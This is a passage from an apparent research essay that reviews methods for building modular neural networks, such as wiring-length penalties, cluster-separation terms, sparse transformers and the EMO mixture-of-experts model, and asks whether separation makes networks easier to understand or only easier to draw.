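If training doesn't produce separate parts by itself, researchers can add a term that rewards them. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, called their method brain-inspired modular training. It gives every neuron a position, as if on a sheet of paper, and adds a cost for each connection:

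$$\text{cost} = \lambda \sum d\,|w|,$$

where $w$ is a weight and $d$ is the distance it spans. Long connections need to be more useful than short ones to survive. Now and then the method also swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, if this shortens the wiring.

A network trained to compute $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$ split into two parallel modules, one for each formula. Another network, trained to combine permutations of four objects, ended with nine active input neurons, the number that group theory predicts for representing permutations as 3 × 3 matrices. One of these neurons gave the sign of the permutation, which is positive for even permutations and negative for odd ones.

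The method lowered accuracy only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits, and not at all on three other tasks, where it stayed at 100%. On the three sets of formulas, though, the error was about 1.3, 8 and 11 times as large as without the method. Liu and colleagues call the drop in performance across all their tasks modest at most, and the errors on the formulas did stay below 0.01. All the networks were tiny, and most trained within minutes on a laptop processor.

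A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 developed three modules that are easy to see in a drawing of the network. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. A majority vote among three would normally still work with one voter missing, so Liu and colleagues' comparison to majority voting does not seem to explain this drop. Although the modules have few connections to each other, the network needs all three to add accurately. A researcher could study separately how each module encodes the numbers, but would have to study them together to learn how the network adds.

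### Penalising connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, dropped the distances and rewarded separation directly. They assign the neurons of a layer to clusters before training and measure

$$C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights inside clusters}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}.$$

Training then minimises the usual error minus $\lambda C$. With $k$ equal clusters and random weights, $C$ is about $1/k$. For an image classifier trained in the ordinary way, the best two-cluster split found had $C = 0.6$, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. This fits the finding by Filan and colleagues that trained networks are more clusterable than shuffled ones, but it also shows that the clusters can remain heavily connected to each other.

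After training with the new term, clusters in the image classifier specialised. One cluster alone was enough to recognise trucks, and removing it ruined truck recognition. When Golechha and colleagues pruned every connection that a given label didn't need, the ordinary network had 61% more weights left than the clustered one. They report no loss in overall performance on the models they tested. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition completely while keeping every weight matrix fully clustered.

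The results for GPT-2 small are harder to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text with four clusters per feed-forward layer, then left only one cluster on at a time. An ordinary fine-tuned model needed all four clusters for about 30% of the samples, compared with about 1% for the clustered model. The researchers interpret this as specialisation, but according to the paper's appendix, only one of the four clusters failed on many samples when left on alone, so any of the other three was enough. Either those three clusters were duplicates rather than specialists, or the model's predictions on these samples depended mostly on its other parts.

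$C$ can also misstate the coupling it is meant to measure, because it depends on weights but not activations. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 from a neuron in its own cluster, whose activation is 5, and a weight of 0.1 from a neuron in another cluster, whose activation is 50. Each contributes 5, so half of the neuron's input comes from outside its cluster, but $C$ for these two weights is 99%. The researchers don't report that this happened, but training that rewards a high $C$ could push the network toward large activations across the boundary. Recording the activations that cross between clusters would show whether it did.

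Separation also reduces the number of features a layer can represent, though this may not affect performance on small tasks. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its number of neurons, so four clusters of 100 neurons have room for far fewer features than one group of 400. Golechha and colleagues count this as an advantage because there are fewer features to search through, but a language model that needs the extra features would perform worse.

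### Setting most weights to zero

Researchers at OpenAI went further in 2025 and trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. For some simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in Python code, they could trace the circuits connection by connection. These circuits were much smaller than the corresponding ones in ordinary models of similar ability. However, sparse models need far more compute to reach the same ability, and keeping the circuits readable in larger models remains unsolved.

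Connection weights of exactly zero avoid one problem from the example of Simon's building, that a hundred weak links can add up to a strong one, because any number of missing connections still adds up to nothing. But a sparse network need not be modular, since a few strong connections can still link every part to every other.

### A shared pool of experts for each document

The largest test of imposed separation uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for every token. Wang and colleagues found that the experts in a standard model mostly specialize in surface features, such as prepositions and proper names, rather than in topics. A single page therefore uses nearly all of them.

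Their model, EMO, relies on the fact that the tokens of one document usually share a topic. During training, the router averages its preferences over the whole document, keeps the $d$ experts with the highest average, and lets every token choose only from this pool:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{top } d \text{ of } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t,$$

where $p_t$ lists the router's probabilities for token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. Suppose there are four experts, a pool of two, and one active expert per token. The probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for the first token and 0.1, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.4 for the second. The first two experts have the highest averages, so the second token has to use expert 2, although the router preferred expert 4. The pool size varies at random between documents, because a model trained with a single size worked badly at any other.

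EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active on any token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that is always active. Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens.

| Test (score in %) | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
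| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The EMO paper describes EMO and the standard model as matching, though EMO is slightly behind on four of the five comparisons. EMO lets a user keep only the experts that matter for one subject. With a quarter of the experts, scores on exam subjects fell by about 1 point for EMO and about 10 for the standard model. With an eighth, they fell by about 3 and 15 points. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so a 15-point loss leaves the standard model scoring little better than chance, while EMO keeps most of its margin over chance.

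The groups of experts also correspond to recognisable topics, such as health, news reporting, and US politics and elections, although nobody labelled the text. The model needed only the boundaries between documents. This is the most encouraging result on imposed separation so far, because it comes from a real language model and the method has little downside.

But the experiment tests whether a group of experts is enough for a subject, not whether other subjects need it. Two subjects could rely on many of the same experts and both pass. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups for gambling or dangerous biology, which would only work if removing a group harmed its own subject and spared the rest. A double dissociation would test this directly. All the groups also share the attention layers, the residual stream and the expert that is always active, so they can affect each other through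 any of these.

In one preliminary test, the researchers took out a group of 32 experts, trained it further and returned it to the full model. The full model improved, but didn't do as well as the group had done by itself. Something about the other 96 experts or the router changed how well the group worked, and a test on an isolated part can't detect that kind of coupling.

### Building in fast and slow parts

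EMO's pool stays the same for a whole document during training while the active experts change from token to token, so its design already contains a fast choice and a slow one. Other designs separate the timescales of the activations themselves. Gao (2026), in *Attention is just another name for coupling?*, added a slow path to a small transformer. The ordinary path handles every token. The slow path averages the activations over blocks of four tokens, processes these averages with its own attention layers, and adds the result back:

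$$x \leftarrow x + \tanh(\gamma)\,\mathrm{Norm}(W y).$$

Here $x$ is a token's vector, $y$ is the slow path's output from the previous block, and $\gamma$ is a learned gate. The gate starts at zero, so the slow path has no effect unless training makes $\gamma$ nonzero.

In an earlier version, training also set how quickly the slow part's memory decayed. Gao reports that this memory shrank to about two tokens, which made the slow part another fast part. Gao makes this remark only once and gives no data, but most of the features in Luo and colleagues' persistent autoencoders had similarly short memories. Averaging over fixed blocks prevents this, because $y$ can't change more than once every four tokens.

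The network then left the slow path unused. The gate stayed below 0.01, and the error was 2.231 nats per byte with the slow path and 2.238 without it, a difference within the noise. This was one run of a model with 0.78 million parameters on a very small text, so a larger model might behave differently. Gao points out that ordinary attention could already cover the whole context and that the text had few long-range patterns that would make a slow path useful.

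Kurikawa's recurrent networks, by contrast, needed units of different speeds. They could remember the context only through their own changing state, whereas Gao's network could look it up. A built-in slow part seems more likely to help when the network has no quicker way to get the same information.

Gao's slow path is slow only in the sense that it changes rarely. Each new value comes from a fresh average and may be quite different from the last one, whereas the mean temperature of a room in Simon's building changes gradually.

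The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, published in 2025, has a fast module that updates several times for each update of a slow one. It attracted attention by solving many of the ARC-AGI visual puzzles with only 27 million parameters. ARC Prize, which maintains the puzzles, then tested which parts of the design mattered. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well in place of the two modules, so the difference in speed explained little of the model's performance. More came from an outer loop that repeatedly refines the model's answer.

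### Easier to understand, or easier to draw?

Some of the improvement from these methods is only visual. When Liu and colleagues swap two neurons together with their connections, the diagram gets tidier but the network computes the same function. They also draw each connection with a thickness that depends on its weight, and they note that the networks look sparse because the eye can't see the thinnest lines. Those weak connections may still affect the network's output if there are enough of them.

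A reader of the Selection Theorems posts distinguished the question of why a cell in the body doesn't both digest food and pump blood from the question of why digesting cells and pumping cells aren't intermingled. The first is about specialisation and the second about location. An ordinary network has no locations, so intermingling is no obstacle if a computer can sort the neurons. A method that only gathers scattered specialised neurons into one place saves a researcher some searching, but doesn't simplify what those neurons do.

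The permutation network passes a stricter test, because its nine neurons match quantities that mathematicians had already defined, and someone who knows the theory can predict what each one should do on a new input. OpenAI's sparse circuits pass it for a few small tasks. Golechha and colleagues have weaker evidence. The embeddings of their clustered transformer suggest that it learned the same method of modular addition as an ordinary transformer, so clustering may make the method easier to locate without changing it. EMO's groups have clear topics, but a quarter of its experts still contain more than 3 billion parameters, and a label such as "health" does little to explain how those parameters produce an answer.

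Researchers could test whether separable parts make a network easier to understand by giving people one part of a modular network and asking them to predict what it does when the network receives new inputs, including inputs that make other parts unusually active. A second group would do the same with a part of equal size from an ordinary network with the same accuracy. If both groups predicted equally well, that would suggest the separation had only made the network easier to draw.
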